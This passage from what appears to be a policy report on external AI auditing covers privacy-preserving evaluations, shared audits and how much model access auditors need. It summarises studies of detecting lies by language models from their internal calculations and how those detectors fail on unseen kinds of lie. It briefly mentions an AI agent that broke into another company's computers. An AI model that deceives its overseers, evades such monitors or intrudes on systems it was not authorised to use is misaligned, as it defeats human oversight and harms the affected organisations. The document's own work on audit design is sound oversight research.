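| Social media, 2023 | Four outside researchers, DailyMotion and LinkedIn | How users interacted with the platforms' recommendations | Users' records, from the researchers |
| Training data, 2024 | EleutherAI, an AI research group | Whether a proprietary training dataset raised safety concerns | The dataset |
| Trial run, 2024 | Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute | How a model handled five rows of biology data | Nothing secret, because public stand-ins replaced the real model and data |
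| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google DeepMind, the auditing group AVERI, Singapore's AI safety institute and the benchmark group MLCommons | How the model answered unreleased test prompts | The model's parameters, from the testers; the prompts and answers, from Google |

The social media audit grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand to remove terrorist content. As with the health research system OpenSAFELY, the researchers wrote their code using invented data, and the code then ran where the real records were held. PySyft also protected the results with differential privacy.

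The UK government's case study *OpenMined* concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but four researchers and two companies that took part voluntarily are too little evidence for a conclusion that strong. The platforms also set the privacy budget, which limits how many precise answers a researcher can get, and data owners can refuse to approve questions they dislike.

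The 2024 trial with Anthropic used a model, GPT-2, and biology data that were both already public, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The trial therefore showed less than OpenMined's summary suggests when it says that Anthropic's model and the institute's data stayed private. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time. At that rate, an investigator with 100 follow-up questions would spend about 47 hours getting them approved and answered.

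The Gemini tests were the first in which both sides protected real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Compared with earlier tests, they are much better evidence that the method works between organisations, although this account also comes from the software's maker. NIST is now working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, which will inform voluntary standards.

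### One audit for several recipients

If regulators in five countries each audited the maker of the hospital's agent by opening 300 records, together they could see 1,500. If one auditor opened 300 and shared the findings instead, that exposure would fall by four-fifths, and the company would have to answer only one set of questions.

Different recipients need different reports. The public might get the conclusion and the main limitations, business customers might also get the results for the version they use, and regulators might get the method and the errors the auditor found. The opened records could stay with the auditor. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the Canadian government's website, supports selective disclosure by advising evaluators to report uncertainty and possible errors but withhold details that could help people misuse a model or spoil the test.

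A shared report needs to include the model's fingerprint so each recipient can check that the report covers the version in use. It should also state how many records the auditor opened, what the company refused to show, and whether an outside count confirmed that the log was complete.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) offers a report template based on business accounting. Reviewers examine how an organisation works as well as its results, partly by interviewing staff. Interviews could help reveal events that were never logged, since an engineer may know about a route that bypasses the log. The paper reports trials on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and describes the evidence as early.

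Under mutual recognition, regulators agree in advance to accept audits that meet each other's standards. This is difficult if a government keeps its standards secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the US government would show its framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies. Allied governments would then have little basis for deciding whether to rely on US evaluations. The EU has tried a more open approach, in which a network of evaluators reviews other evaluators' assessments. MLex reports that this could add to companies' worries about confidentiality.

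Sharing an audit is risky because every regulator can end up relying on the same weak work. If an audit has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, five regulators who share it would all miss the fault 30 per cent of the time. Five independent audits, each with the same chance of error, would all miss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). Real audits are never fully independent, because auditors use similar methods, so the benefit of repeating them is smaller. Still, it makes sense to have a second auditor repeat part of the work with a fresh random sample.

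Recipients sometimes have little choice about whose evaluation to rely on. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body that got to test it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Any other government that wanted a view from outside the United States had only the institute's evaluation.

### Is limited access enough?

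Auditors usually want more access to a model than its developer wants to give. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured what auditors gain from more access, data and computing power. The researchers trained small detection programs to carry out three kinds of audit and varied the information available to each program.

In the first audit, the programs estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Giving a large enough program more test queries, up to 100 instead of 4, reduced its error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internal calculations reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between the groups appears in the model's answers. A regulator could probably use test queries to check the hospital's system for ranking job applicants without seeing how it works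 inside.

Access mattered much more for detecting a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. The programs did no better than guessing when they saw only the final yes-or-no answers, however many queries they had. Their detection score rose by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, once they could see the model's raw score and internal calculations.

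In the third audit, the programs looked for lies by four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal data, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer of the model's internal calculations, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 conversations. More layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor could therefore need only a small part of the model's internals, which may be easier for a developer to accept.

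These programs' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, even with full access and all the data, and more access sometimes made them worse. A developer could fairly object to handing over its model's internals for a test this unreliable. The other two audits used only very small models, and none of the three used operational metadata. The results therefore show how much the access needed depends on the audit's question, but not how much access a particular audit needs.

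Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the debate overlooks the auditor's secrets. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its model to answer them. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. The developer, for its part, wants to protect the model's parameters, its design and the details of its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues say that a mutual privacy problem exists when

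P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private.

A promise to delete the test questions may not be enough. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several AI providers in November, including failures affecting requests that customers had marked for no retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 services from its no-retention list.

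Protected hardware can resolve much of the conflict between giving auditors deeper access and keeping the developer's model private. A lie detector running on that hardware could read the model's internal calculations and release only a score. But both sides have to agree on the program beforehand, which works much better for a routine test than for an investigation.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They needed to be able to ask more questions when the first seven turned up something unexpected, and better cryptography wouldn't have helped them much with that.

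The table below gives the least intrusive data that is likely to answer some common oversight questions, provided that an auditor can check it.

| Oversight question | Least intrusive data likely to answer it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much do hospitals use an AI agent? | Quarterly totals for a large, fixed group of hospitals | Differences between hospitals |
| Do staff check what the agent sends? | Weekly counts of approvals by time taken, and about 300 opened records a year | Emails that never reached the log |
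| What do people use a chatbot for? | Usage summaries with noise or large minimum group sizes | Rare uses |
| Could a customer have trained a model above a legal threshold? | Chip-hours from bills, or one yes-or-no answer from several providers | Training on the customer's own chips |
| Is a customer secretly training a model? | A classifier's result, calculated inside the data centre | Training that the customer has disguised |
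| Do users get the model that the auditor tested? | The model's fingerprint, and attestations or proofs for a random sample of replies | Faults that the test didn't cover |
| Does a system treat groups of people differently? | Its answers to many test queries | The reason for the difference |
| Did a chatbot reproduce protected articles? | A random sample of its answers, without identifiers | Most individual cases |
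| Is anyone using a model to plan an attack? | The text of flagged conversations, for a few authorised staff | Conversations that nobody flags |
| Has a company reported every serious incident? | Frequent commitments to its logs, and a right to inspect the logs | Incidents that left no record |
| Why did an AI agent break into another company's computers? | Full logs, access to the model and freedom to ask new questions | Actions that the logs don't show |
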